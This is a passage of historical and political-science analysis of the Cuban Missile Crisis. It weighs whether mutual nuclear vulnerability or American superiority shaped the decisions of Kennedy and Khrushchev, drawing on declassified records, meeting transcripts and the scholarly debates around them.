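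Kristensen and Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, count 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba by the time the blockade began. Eighty were for short-range cruise missiles and 12 for battlefield rockets. These could have hit an invasion force or the American base at Guantanamo, but not an American city. Another 24, for intermediate-range missiles that never arrived, stayed aboard their ship. The rest were 36 one-megaton warheads for medium-range missiles and six bombs for Il-28 aircraft. Preble and Ruiz quote the same researchers as saying that only about 95 to 100 of the 158 were readily available for use. Only six to eight of the medium-range missiles were operational when the order came to dismantle them. These could have reached Washington, Houston or Dallas, and Norris estimates that one warhead on such a city would have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

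By 28 October, the Cuban missiles had increased the number of Soviet ballistic missiles able to hit the United States by less than a fifth. Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote that the Soviets had suddenly doubled that number. Their claim fits the completed plan, under which 40 launchers in Cuba would have joined about 42 intercontinental missiles. They add that Kennedy and his advisers knew the Soviets could already hit the United States without Cuba. Kennedy said so publicly on 22 October, describing Americans as used to "living daily on the bull's eye of Soviet missiles".

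American officials thought the Soviet force was larger than it was. The CIA believed that the Soviets had 60 to 65 operational intercontinental missiles, and Bernstein gives the American estimate as about 75. McNamara told senators in September 1962 that the Soviets could put about 200 bombers over North America. But he doubted, wrongly, that the warheads for Cuba had arrived. Leaders' beliefs matter more than the true count for a theory about restraint, and American leaders probably overestimated the damage the Soviet Union could do from its own territory.

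America's allies were much more exposed than the United States. The Soviet Union had over 550 medium- and intermediate-range missiles on its own territory, many probably aimed at Europe. An American president might have hoped that the United States would escape retaliation, but he could hardly have promised West Germany or Britain that they would.

### What a first strike could have achieved

During the Berlin confrontation of 1961, Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for Bundy, examined whether the United States could disarm the Soviet Union. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, began with the existing war plan, under which a full attack was expected to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population in the first 72 hours. He doubted that a president would order this over a setback to three American divisions in Germany. He also thought the Soviets were bound to notice such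 a large attack starting, so "Soviet retaliation is inevitable", most probably against American and European cities.

Kaysen proposed studying a much smaller surprise raid. He listed 88 aiming points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases from which bombers could go on to the United States, and two points at each of eight suspected missile sites. Strikes on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. If 21 bombers hit two points each and the rest hit one each, 41 would be enough. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the force on the way, so he raised the number to 55. The bombers would cross the Soviet frontier at low altitude, at scattered points, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. He estimated that the raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and perhaps only half a million.

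On paper this was close to a disarming strike. But Kaysen admitted that the number of missile sites was uncertain, that Soviet bombers might have dispersed or be in the air, and that submarines might be at sea. If the Soviets detected the approaching raid, they might launch most of their force. However skilfully the Americans carried out the raid, some Soviet weapons "could conceivably escape". He estimated the full Soviet long-range force, including medium bombers that could use the staging bases, at between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons. If a twentieth of that had survived and reached the United States, the attack would have totalled 50 to 100 megatons.

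In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen* (1986), Kaysen explained that he and his collaborator Henry Rowen had wanted to see what such a plan would look like, and he did not think he had recommended anything. Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to ask his generals about it. Burr (2001) recounts in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* that the president also wanted to know how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. The answer was five to ten minutes if the crews were on alert and the missiles fuelled, and up to three hours if they were not. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing plan and in effect turned Kaysen's proposal down. The plan that replaced the existing one in August 1962 let the president hold back some attacks, but every option was still massive.

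The United States therefore entered the missile crisis with no option for the small raid that might have worked, only a large attack that Kaysen had expected to provoke retaliation. The Soviet targets had also become harder to destroy. An American intelligence estimate in late 1961 showed only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, according to The American Prospect (1994). A year later there were about ten times as many, and more than half were in silos, whereas Kaysen had assumed that every target was unprotected. The United States had gained missiles as well, but in 1961 Kaysen had judged American missiles too unreliable and inaccurate for such an attack. Surprise would also have been especially difficult to achieve during a crisis. The Soviet government announced on 23 October that it was raising the readiness of its forces, although little is known about how far it raised it.

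The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a top-secret government group, estimated each year how a general nuclear war would turn out. After one of its briefings, on 20 July 1961, Kennedy remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race" (National Security Archive, 2014). In its 1962 report, the group concluded that the American strategic military posture would remain superior to the Soviet one after either of the two wars it examined. In 1963 it found no such advantage, according to the archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War*. Both countries would suffer very severe damage even if the United States struck first, and Kennedy concluded that there was a "nuclear stalemate".

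The 1962 finding compared the two sides' positions after a war, the comparison Jervis rejected. It was not a forecast that the United States would escape serious harm.

### Why a large advantage can leave a country vulnerable

Suppose that the Soviet Union has n weapons and that each gets through with probability q. To get through, a weapon has to survive the first strike, launch properly and pass any defences. The probability that a given weapon fails is 1 − q. If the weapons succeed or fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one arrives is

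1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If n = 40, close to the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles, and q = 5 percent, the probability that at least one missile arrives is about 87 percent, and on average two arrive. The 5 percent is illustrative, since nobody has a reliable figure. To bring the chance of any missile arriving below 10 percent, the attacker would have to reduce q to about a quarter of one percent, which means that the attack and the defences together would have to stop each missile with a probability of more than 99.7 percent.

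The same arithmetic applies to the bombers. If all 160 took off and American defences had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, at least one would still get through about four times in five. Norris may be right that the defences were formidable, but stopping every bomber would be very hard.

It is doubtful, however, that each missile's chance of arriving is independent of the others'. A surprise raid like Kaysen's would catch nearly all the Soviet forces on the ground or, if the Soviets noticed it, catch few of them. Suppose that four times in five the raid achieves complete surprise and nothing gets through, and that otherwise each of the 40 missiles has a 25 percent chance of arriving. Each missile's overall chance of arriving is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one arrives falls from 87 percent to about 20 percent. In those cases, though, about ten missiles arrive instead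 of two.

A president probably should not prefer the second set of odds, though a gambler might, because a one-in-five chance of losing ten cities is far above the few percent at which the critical-risk formula made standing firm unreasonable. Still, an optimistic planner and a frightened president could look at the same forces and disagree about whether the country was vulnerable, because the planner would assume that surprise would work, while the president would have to consider what would happen if it failed.

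General Sweeney had told Kennedy that even a large air strike would miss some of the missiles in Cuba. Those missiles were close to Florida, in the open, and constantly photographed. If the Air Force could not promise to destroy all of them, it could hardly promise to destroy every missile and bomber in the Soviet Union.

### Whether superiority decided the outcome

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that the American nuclear advantage helped decide the crisis. In *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), he accepts that crises are contests in risk-taking but says that the nuclear balance affects how much risk each side will bear. A state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can push further, and its opponent gives way first. This argument for superiority is consistent with the critical-risk formula.

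Kroenig relies partly on the testimony of participants. Douglas Dillon credited American nuclear superiority with making the Soviets retreat, and General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, claimed that it had emboldened American officials, a statement Kroenig calls a "smoking gun". Both men are weak witnesses. Preble and Ruiz point out that Dillon did not know about the trade of missiles in Turkey, so his explanation of the Soviet retreat did not account for that concession. LeMay commanded forces whose value was in dispute. The historian Campbell Craig, whom Preble and Ruiz quote, objects that the real smoking gun would be a similar statement from Kennedy, and Kroenig does not offer one.

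Preble and Ruiz base their own case on what Kennedy said. On 16 October he asked his advisers, "What difference does it make?" and added, "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." After the crisis he told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". Preble and Ruiz conclude that the American advantage was irrelevant to him when he made his decision.

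The remark of 16 October is good evidence that Kennedy already thought the United States was vulnerable, because he made it on the first day, before he had any policy to defend. The later remark is weaker evidence, because he made it after a success and was describing how he would have reacted. Kennedy could have feared the small Soviet force and still acted more boldly than he would have against a large one, so neither remark shows whether he would have imposed the blockade if the Soviet Union had had 3,500 deliverable weapons and the United States 300.

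Kennedy also cared about how the balance looked. Kahan and Long quote his later explanation that the missiles "would have politically changed the balance of power", or appeared to, and that "appearances contribute to reality". He may have thought superiority was useless in a war and still feared the consequences if allies and rivals believed the United States was losing it.

American superiority could have affected Khrushchev even if it gave Kennedy no confidence. General Gribkov, whom Norris quotes, recalled that Khrushchev and his military advisers knew the Americans were ahead by about 17 to 1. Norris thinks 12 to 1 is nearer the truth for weapons ready to use. Kahan and Long describe Soviet leaders in 1961 and 1962 as afraid that the United States was acquiring the means to destroy their nuclear forces. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, responded to Gilpatric's speech by accusing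 the Americans of preparing a surprise attack. Khrushchev had reason to worry that war would destroy his country while doing much less damage to the United States.

Marc Trachtenberg's 1985 article *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* considers whether American nuclear superiority played no role, a deciding one or something in between. It concludes that the strategic balance mattered in 1962 and that nuclear forces can have political influence, but warns that this reveals little about the basic issues of policy. That limit is sensible because, if the imbalance made Khrushchev more cautious in October, it may also have helped persuade him to send the missiles in May.

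The Soviet retreat fits two explanations equally well. Khrushchev may have withdrawn because his nuclear forces were weaker, or because he feared any nuclear war and would have withdrawn even at parity. The United States also had a large conventional advantage in the Caribbean, which would have given him reason to retreat whatever the nuclear balance. Separating these causes would require evidence of how Khrushchev weighed them, and the Soviet record contains little of it.

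Preble and Ruiz report a more general objection to Kroenig's theory, made by Todd Sechser. If the nuclear balance determines resolve and both sides know the balance, the weaker side should concede before a crisis begins, and if they don't know it, it can't guide their decisions. In 1962 both sides knew who was ahead and had a crisis anyway. This is a good argument against treating the balance as decisive. It is a weaker argument against the claim that the balance is one influence among several, because each side may still have been unsure how much the other cared about Cuba, or how frightened its leader was.

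### What the statistical studies found

Kroenig also tested his argument statistically in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He compared 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. This evidence is relevant, but the pairings are not all independent, because one crisis can supply several. The result also depends on deciding who won each crisis. Recording 1962 as a plain American victory, for example, leaves out the American agreement to remove its missiles from Turkey.

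Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behavior. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), as Preble and Ruiz report, they found that nuclear states threatening non-nuclear ones succeeded in 16 percent of their attempts, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 33 percent. According to Avey, they also found that nuclear superiority did not help states compel others.

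These percentages do not show that acquiring nuclear weapons halves a state's chance of success, because nuclear states may make more ambitious demands or issue threats more casually, and their targets may be unusually stubborn. The comparison also concerns targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas both sides could in 1962. Still, it poses a difficulty for Kroenig's argument. A nuclear monopoly is the most extreme form of superiority, and if it brings no visible advantage in making demands, it is not obvious why a lead of 12 to 1 should.

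The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kroenig looks at who prevailed once two nuclear states were in a crisis, while Sechser and Fuhrmann look at whether threats worked across a much wider set of disputes. A larger arsenal could help a little in the first situation and not at all in the second. But Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin, whom Preble and Ruiz cite, studied crises between very unequal nuclear states and found that numerical superiority gave no benefit or even hurt, because the weaker side showed more resolve when its survival was at stake.

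This work is of little help in explaining one particular crisis, because there have been few confrontations between nuclear powers and they differ in geography, stakes and leaders. A close study of the decisions can at least check whether the people involved reasoned as a theory requires. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the positions of key ExComm members and finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was a crucial predictor of the policies they chose. That favors vulnerability over superiority as an explanation of American decisions, but it doesn't show what influenced Soviet ones.

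### How much vulnerability there was

Some recent critics of the thesis doubt that secure mutual vulnerability is common. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that states struggle to build forces that can survive a first strike, and can lose that protection as a rival's weapons and intelligence improve. Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) uses American records from the 1970s to explain why the superpowers kept competing even when both had enormous arsenals. In related work with Austin Long, Green argues that retaliatory forces were more vulnerable than most scholars had assumed. On this view, a state that seeks an advantage may be reasonably betting that it can escape vulnerability, or that its rival is trying to.

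Avey accepts much of this, but replies that technology and politics push some nuclear states toward competition harder than others, and that leaders can still fear inadvertent escalation while their governments compete. A government may spend heavily on weapons for destroying the enemy's missiles and still have no confidence that those weapons would work in a war. This reply preserves the prediction that nuclear states will avoid major war with each other, but abandons the expectation that they will stop seeking an advantage.

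*Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017) found something similar in American and Soviet records. It dates the technical basis for a durable balance to the early or middle 1960s, but neither government was ever convinced the balance would last, and each kept trying to escape it by building new forces or changing its strategy. *Prying the Bond that Ties* (Ruscoe 2019) puts the change later, arguing that for most of the 1960s the United States could have denied the Soviet Union the ability to strike back, and that both sides had second-strike capability only toward the end of the decade.

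Much of this disagreement comes from the standard each author applies. Milne counts two states as mutually vulnerable if, under likely conditions of conflict, neither can guarantee a successful disarming attack. By that test the United States was probably vulnerable in October 1962, because no American planner could guarantee one. If the test is whether the Soviet Union could be sure of doing unacceptable damage after an American first strike, the Soviet Union probably failed it. Its bombers were few and faced strong defences, many of its missiles were slow to launch, and its submarines would have played no part in retaliation.

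Only the Soviet Union, then, faced assured destruction in any general war. The United States faced a serious chance of losing some cities, perhaps many, and had to expect terrible damage to its European allies. American leaders therefore had reason to fear some retaliation but could not be certain of it, which is a weaker premise than the one Jervis stated.

If that fear was enough to restrain Kennedy, the thesis may apply to more rivalries than its proponents claimed, including those in which one side has a small and imperfect force. But the weaker premise also makes restraint less automatic. Waltz assumed that even a careless estimate of the damage would show a catastrophe. In 1962 such an estimate could have ranged from no Soviet warheads landing to several dozen, and military men did read the situation differently. In September 1961 General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air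 Command, doubted the low estimates of Soviet missiles but still advised Kennedy to strike first if general war became inevitable, once the Americans had located the main Soviet nuclear targets.

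## What fear of nuclear war did to the decisions of October 1962

If nuclear danger restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, fear of nuclear war must have changed what each man did. The clearest American change came between 16 and 20 October, when Kennedy and most of his advisers gave up the idea of opening with an air strike and chose a blockade.

### From air strike to blockade

On the morning of 16 October, ExComm knew of one launch site in Cuba. Nobody could tell Kennedy how many more there were, when the missiles would be ready to fire, or whether their warheads had arrived. He still said that the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles. McNamara insisted that any air strike come before any of the missiles were operational. He did not know what control Moscow had over the warheads, and feared that a Soviet officer in Cuba might fire after an American attack without waiting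 for orders. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that anyone could find out exactly when the missiles would be operational. He wanted a surprise attack as soon as the Air Force had located its targets.

By the evening of 16 October, the missiles looked easy to destroy. The CIA thought that even rifle fire could damage them, and that they might be fully operational within two weeks. According to Naftali and Zelikow's edited transcript, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the Joint Chiefs favored an attack whether or not the missiles were ready, because they presumed that the Soviet Union would not start a nuclear war. They would rather have done nothing than bomb only the missiles, because they thought such a limited strike would invite reprisals from whatever was left. Kennedy preferred the limited strike. He thought that attacking a long list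 of targets would amount to an invasion and increase the danger in the rest of the world.

By 18 October photographs had revealed sites for the longer-range missiles, and the Chiefs had drawn up five target lists, the shortest needing 52 sorties and the longest 2,002. Rusk and McNamara now argued for a large attack. But Llewellyn Thompson, until recently the ambassador in Moscow, warned that a surprise attack would kill many Russians and might end in general war. George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared such an attack to Pearl Harbor. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) recalls passing the president a note saying he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime leader, had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. On 20 October the president chose the blockade, with an air strike in preparation.

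### Kim and Martín's test

Yang Gyu Kim and Félix Martín use these debates in *At the Brink of Nuclear War* to find out what kind of nuclear danger restrains people. They follow five officials through four meetings. Kennedy's tapes cover the first three. He held the fourth in the White House residence, out of reach of his microphones, so for that one they rely on unusually detailed minutes. Their account of the positions comes to roughly this:

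| | 16 October, morning | 16 October, evening | 18 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Surprise strike | Extensive surprise strike | Extensive surprise strike | Air strike |
| McNamara | Strike only before missiles are ready | Extensive strike | Extensive strike, warning acceptable | Blockade, then negotiation |
| Rusk | Open to force, prefers other pressure | Wants to discuss warnings before a strike | Large attack on a legal basis | Blockade |
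| Bundy | Undecided | Limited surprise strike | Interested in a missile trade | Air strike |
| Kennedy | Will take out the missiles, mostly listens | Limited strike | Warning, then limited strike | Blockade, with a strike ready |

Kim and Martín take the nuclear revolution thesis to predict that American officials would avoid violence simply because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. They hypothesize instead that officials would consider force as long as Soviet nuclear retaliation looked infeasible. They count retaliation as feasible if Moscow can deliver the weapons, or if American forces give Moscow a political justification by destroying populated cities or being about to. Otherwise, they reason, Washington could expect Moscow not to answer conventional bombing with nuclear weapons, because doing so would be ruinous for the Soviet Union.

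They score each position on a scale from 0, for doing nothing, to 5, for maximum retaliation including nuclear weapons. Non-military pressure scores 1, and a non-violent use of military force combined with political assurances scores 2. A limited surprise strike scores 3, and an extensive one scores 4. The average score rose as officials learned how much the Soviets were building, then fell at the fourth meeting, when the CIA reported that about eight missiles were ready to fire.

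Kim and Martín conclude that Soviet possession of nuclear weapons did not restrain these men. Everyone in the room knew that the Soviet Union could already hit the United States from its own territory, and most of them still proposed to bomb Soviet troops. They drew back when they saw that the particular attack they were planning could lead to retaliation. Some missiles would probably survive it, a local commander might control them, and the bombing would kill a great many Soviet soldiers.

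Taylor and Bundy do not fit the pattern. Taylor admitted that even the largest attack might not destroy every missile, but he expected the Soviets to respond with no more than "some conventional bombing." Bundy, unlike his colleagues, came to favor the air strike just as the missiles became ready, hoping to present Moscow with an accomplished fact. Kim and Martín explain such differences by saying that each man judged the likelihood of retaliation for himself. That works for Taylor, whose estimate is on tape, but it is less convincing for anyone whose estimate has to be inferred from the policy he supported, because the argument is then circular.

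The thesis they reject is also stricter than the one Jervis defended. He held that being able to retaliate after an attack is enough to produce restraint, not that merely owning nuclear weapons is. A finding that officials became cautious when they thought some missiles would survive a strike is fairly close to what he would have expected. A bigger problem for his thesis is that the same officials seem to have given little weight on 16 October to the missiles and bombers based in the Soviet Union.

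### Whether the operational missiles changed their minds

Kennedy's advisers had begun to favor a blockade over a strike before anyone told them that a missile was ready. In a summary he dictated late on 18 October, reproduced in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*, Kennedy said that opinions "had obviously switched" during the day from a first strike on the missile sites to a blockade. That morning's briefing had indicated that the missiles might not be ready for as much as a week. Analysts judged two sites operational on 19 October, according to *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow 2001), and Taylor told Kennedy the same morning that he had noticed a drift away from a purely military solution for "a couple of days."

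The previous night's agreement on a blockade fell apart on 19 October, so the news did not simply push people toward that option. Bundy announced that after a sleepless night he had decided an air strike was necessary, and Taylor, Dillon, CIA director John McCone and former secretary of state Dean Acheson agreed with him. Kim and Martín skip from the late morning of 18 October to the afternoon of 20 October, so they miss the swing to the blockade, the swing away from it, and the day of argument that restored support for it.

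A weaker version of Kim and Martín's claim still holds. Officials could worry about a missile before it was ready, as McNamara had said on the first evening. He told Kennedy that "the danger of starting military action after they acquire a nuclear capability" was so great that the government would probably decide against it. This is Kim and Martín's best single piece of evidence, because McNamara stated the rule before he had to apply it and then followed it. They concede that they cannot be certain whether Rusk or the others accepted his reasoning.

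Other things changed between 18 and 20 October as well:

- Lawyers advised that the United States could impose a blockade without declaring war, and a State Department official predicted that the Organization of American States would approve it. Kennedy had said on the 18th that he was most anxious to avoid declaring war.
- McNamara and some military representatives accepted that an air strike might still work after a blockade, though Taylor had his doubts. Robert Kennedy seized on this and began to describe the blockade as a first step. From then on, officials who wanted to bomb could vote for the blockade without giving anything up.
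- The air strike came to look less effective. McNamara said on the 20th that it would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. Nor did the CIA know where all of them were: the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* notes that it had not found every site.

Only the last of these has much to do with nuclear retaliation, and even then a general might have ordinary military reasons to object to a strike that misses a third of its targets. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* list four advantages that McNamara claimed for the blockade. It would cause the least trouble with allies, avoid a surprise attack contrary to American tradition, suit America's role as leader of the free world, and avoid a sudden move that might escalate to general war. Rusk also feared escalation, but he added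 that a sudden strike had no support in law or morality.

The coding of positions is loose too. Kim and Martín sometimes code McNamara's blockade as gradual escalation, a category they reserve for non-military measures, and sometimes as hedging, which involves military force. They treat Kennedy as a steady hedger, although he began by promising to take out the missiles and favored a limited strike for two days after that. McNamara had already sketched a blockade on 16 October as a middle course between diplomacy and attack, so coding him as a 4 that evening oversimplifies his position. They place Dillon and McCone in the air strike camp on 20 October, but Naftali and Zelikow count both among those who wanted to begin with a blockade and use it as an ultimatum. The minutes give some support to both readings. They record Robert Kennedy saying that both men backed the air strike plan with minor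 variations, and then record McCone opposing an air strike.

Even the number of missiles is uncertain. The CIA's briefing script put eight ready to fire that day, while the minutes give sixteen that could fire about eighteen hours after an order. The finding rests on five people, four meetings and a six-point scale, so a few such choices could change the shape of the curve. It is persuasive about McNamara and suggests a motive others may have shared.

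### Kennedy's route to nuclear war ran through Berlin

Kennedy himself feared that attacking Cuba would lead to nuclear war, whether or not the missiles there were ready. On the morning of 19 October, he told the Joint Chiefs that a quick air strike would remove the danger from the missiles, but that the Soviets were bound to respond, probably by taking West Berlin. Since NATO could not hold the city with conventional forces, his only option would then be to "fire nuclear weapons", which he called "a hell of an alternative."

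Jervis attributes this reasoning to leaders under mutual vulnerability. Kennedy expected to win the first fight easily but decided against it because later ones might lead to nuclear war. His remarks are good evidence of this reasoning because he was speaking privately to men who wanted him to attack and were unlikely to be impressed by appeals to caution. Besides nuclear war, he feared how other governments would react. He said that the allies did not care about Cuba and would see "trigger-happy Americans who lost Berlin". On 20 October he worried about whether Latin American governments would find a blockade strong enough.

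LeMay, who was in the room, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He thought the Soviets would leave Berlin alone if Kennedy told them he would fight for it. He also thought the blockade "will lead right into war" because it would give them time to hide the missiles and prepare their aircraft. Taylor argued on October 20 that attacking the missiles was less risky than leaving them in place. So fear of war did not lead everyone to the same policy. Mutual vulnerability can explain why Kennedy asked which step was most likely to end in a nuclear exchange, but his answer depended on a guess about Soviet behavior that capable officers disputed.

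Kennedy's next actions do not suggest that the operational missiles had frightened him out of an attack. He read aloud to the Chiefs that two of the sites were now operational. A few minutes after the meeting, according to a private note Bundy made later, Kennedy asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open until he got back to Washington.

Kennedy's worry about allies also bears on Waltz's claim that having only two great powers helped to keep the peace. Under that theory, neither power should care much what its smaller allies think, because losing one would hardly affect the balance. But Kennedy cared a great deal, as did his advisers, who on 27 October were ready to endanger a settlement to keep Turkey's confidence. Fear of retaliation, on the other hand, appears in the record about where Jervis would predict it. The evidence from 1962 therefore fits his thesis better than Waltz's theory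 of two-power stability.

The victory is modest. The allies wanted, among other things, assurance that the United States would risk nuclear war for them, so concern for them was partly tied to the nuclear danger. Waltz's theory could also be wrong about alliances and still be right that two powers watching each other make fewer mistakes than five or six would.

### A risk that Kennedy tried to limit

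Jervis, whom Kim and Martín quote, later borrowed Schelling's phrase to call the blockade "a threat that leaves something to chance". Kennedy told his advisers on October 20 that it would bring Soviet reprisals, possibly a blockade of Berlin, and that about fifty missiles might be operational in Cuba by mid-December if he did nothing else. Taylor found that delay intolerable, as would any official who feared the missiles above all. Kennedy accepted a growing threat from the missiles to reduce the chance of war that week, and he left the next move to Khrushchev.

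Kennedy then left less of the blockade to chance. The New York Review of Books recounts that he shrank the blockade zone from 800 miles to 500 on the advice of the British ambassador, which gave Soviet captains longer to receive new orders. The Americans picked a harmless, Panamanian-owned freighter for the first boarding. Kennedy had also decided to leave oil off the list of banned goods, at least at first. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting of the Executive Committee* notes that the Navy therefore let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* through to Havana, where crowds celebrated its arrival.

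A leader in a pure contest of nerve would have had little reason to take any of these steps, because each one reduced the pressure on the other side. But Kennedy was also assembling an invasion force and preparing air strikes. He seems to have wanted to make Khrushchev fear a deliberate American attack, but to avoid an accidental fight at sea. This was a more careful use of risk than the one in Schelling's image of two people roped together on a slope.

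Khrushchev was careful as well. On 24 October he sent Kennedy a cable threatening to ignore the blockade, while the ships carrying his missiles turned back. He did not want the Americans to board those ships and inspect his most advanced weapons. That would have been reason enough to recall them, so the decision is not clear evidence that he feared nuclear war.

### The U-2 and the Turkish missiles

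By the end of the second week, Kennedy was worried about the missiles in Cuba themselves. On 26 October he said the question still came down to "whether they're going to fire the missiles." The next day, after a U-2 was shot down, he set aside his own policy of attacking the battery responsible.

This may be the clearest case in the crisis of a leader becoming more cautious as war came closer. The policy had seemed reasonable when it was hypothetical, but once an American pilot was dead, carrying it out meant killing Soviet soldiers within hours of receiving two letters from Khrushchev that proposed a settlement. Kennedy lost little by waiting, however, because he could still attack a day later, when the military expected to be ready for much larger strikes. His restraint is therefore consistent with both a fear of escalation and the ordinary patience of a negotiator expecting a reply.

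Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed trading away the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which made that concession harder for him. Preble and Ruiz quote him as saying, when Khrushchev's public demand arrived on the morning of 27 October, that "any other rational man" would think it "a very fair trade". Bundy replied that the allies would lose faith in American guarantees, and said this was the view of everyone in the government who dealt with alliances. The New York Review of Books quotes him as adding that the allies' attitude was "irrational" and "crazy" but still "a terribly powerful fact."

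Some of Kennedy's advisers were also open to concessions, so Preble and Ruiz overstate the case when they present the trade as his rejection of his whole national security apparatus. Kennedy raised the idea on 18 October, and Bundy then developed it, suggesting that the bargaining could go on alongside a sudden strike. On 20 October McNamara said that the United States would have to offer something to get the missiles out, and Stevenson pressed for giving up both the Jupiters and the base at Guantanamo. Kennedy refused to discuss Guantanamo because giving it up would look like an act of fear. He was willing to give up the Jupiters, but only later and only if the Russians asked.

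Panic on the last weekend therefore did not produce the concession, though the danger seems to have affected when Kennedy made it and how much opposition he was prepared to override. On the tape of October 27, he complained that he might soon have to order hundreds of sorties and perhaps an invasion, all because he would not take missiles out of Turkey. He was comparing a small concession with a conventional war. That comparison favored the trade even without considering nuclear weapons, though he had been saying for eleven days that such a war might become nuclear.

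### What Khrushchev feared

Khrushchev's letter of 26 October is the most vivid evidence on the Soviet side. He told Kennedy that they were both pulling on a rope with a knot of war in it, and that if they kept pulling, even the man who had tied the knot would be unable to undo it. They would then have to cut it, and Kennedy understood "of what terrible forces our countries dispose." This is very nearly the argument of the nuclear revolution thesis. But Khrushchev wanted a promise from Kennedy, and he might have written the same thing if he was not frightened himself but hoped that Kennedy was. The letter is more credible because he offered to give up something he valued.

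Khrushchev's private remarks, which the party official Vladimir Malin recorded in rough notes of Presidium meetings, are a better guide. According to these notes, Khrushchev told his colleagues on 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, that he had meant to frighten the Americans away from Cuba, not to start a war, and that an attack on the island followed by a Soviet response could grow into a big war. On 25 October he proposed withdrawing the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. He made this proposal two days before the U-2 was lost, so the accidents of 27 October cannot be what first persuaded him to retreat. On the 27th he judged that the Americans would probably not attack, and he added the removal of the American bases in Turkey to his demands.

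Malin's notes are fragmentary, and Khrushchev had to make a retreat sound sensible to men who could remove him. Still, he offered more when he thought an attack was near and raised his demands when he thought it wasn't. On this evidence, fear restrained him, but a little relief was enough for him to start bargaining again, as Trachtenberg's criticism of Waltz would lead one to expect.

Khrushchev wrote most directly about nuclear war in his reply to Castro on 30 October. He said the strike Castro had urged would have started a thermonuclear world war, in which the Soviet Union would have suffered greatly and Cuba would have burned first. By then he had already decided to withdraw the missiles, and he was defending that decision to an ally who felt betrayed. The letter shows that he thought a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for his own side, but not whether he withdrew the missiles for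 that reason or because he was about to lose Cuba.

He had every reason to expect to lose it. The United States could fly hundreds of sorties a day over the island, and the Soviet Union could not send reinforcements through the blockade. Bundy later gave this explanation considerable weight. E-International Relations' *The Role of Nuclear Weapons during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a student essay, quotes him in support of the view that "it was conventional superiority on the scene that determined the eventual outcome."

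Local superiority helps explain which side gave up more, but it explains much less about why the fighting never started. Khrushchev had the stronger army around Berlin, as Kennedy kept saying, and could have retaliated there. Oleg Troyanovsky, one of his foreign policy aides, recalled that when a senior diplomat suggested putting pressure on the city, Khrushchev snapped that he was trying to get out of one predicament and did not need another. Conventional superiority also gave Kennedy a reason to attack Cuba, but he did not. The two explanations work best together. American strength in the Caribbean meant that Khrushchev would lose if the fight stayed there, and the danger of nuclear war gave both men a reason not to let it spread.

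### Whether the world wars would have been enough

The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were "essentially irrelevant" to the peace between the superpowers. In his view, leaders who remembered the Second World War already knew that another one would be a disaster, the victors of 1945 were fairly content with what they had, and Soviet doctrine did not call for a direct attack on the West. He compared nuclear and conventional war to falls from a fiftieth-floor and a fifth-floor window. The first is more horrible to think about, but sensible people avoid both.

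Khrushchev's letter gives him some support. "I have participated in two wars", Khrushchev wrote, and he knew that "war ends when it has rolled through cities and villages." He was describing wars he had fought without nuclear weapons. He did not allude to the forces that the two countries now had until several sentences later.

Jervis answered Mueller in the same journal that year. He argued that nuclear war, without denying that conventional war was dreadful, differed from it in ways that matter to a leader deciding whether to take a risk. A nuclear war could ruin the winner as well as the loser within hours, before anyone had time to reconsider, and neither side could hope to prevent this by fighting cleverly. In a conventional war a government can always imagine a quick victory. Memories of the First World War were fresh in 1939 but did not prevent another war. Mueller replies that it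 took a leader as unusual as Hitler, who wanted war, to start the second.

The evidence from October 1962 favors Jervis, though not overwhelmingly. Kennedy could imagine a quick victory in Cuba, and his generals were promising him one. Memories of the last war had made some of them more eager to fight; LeMay, for one, had taken Munich as the lesson of the 1930s. On October 18 and again on October 19, Kennedy weighed their promise of victory against the risk of a nuclear exchange. A purely conventional war over Berlin might also have frightened him, perhaps enough to restrain him, but he would have had more time to stop it, and American cities would have been in much less danger meanwhile.

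Mueller's claim is hard to test on this crisis because, without nuclear weapons, Khrushchev could not have sent nuclear missiles to Cuba and this dispute would not have arisen. His argument is stronger for the decades in which neither side came close to fighting than for these thirteen days, when both leaders kept returning to the danger of nuclear war.

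## How nuclear forces raised the risk of accidental war

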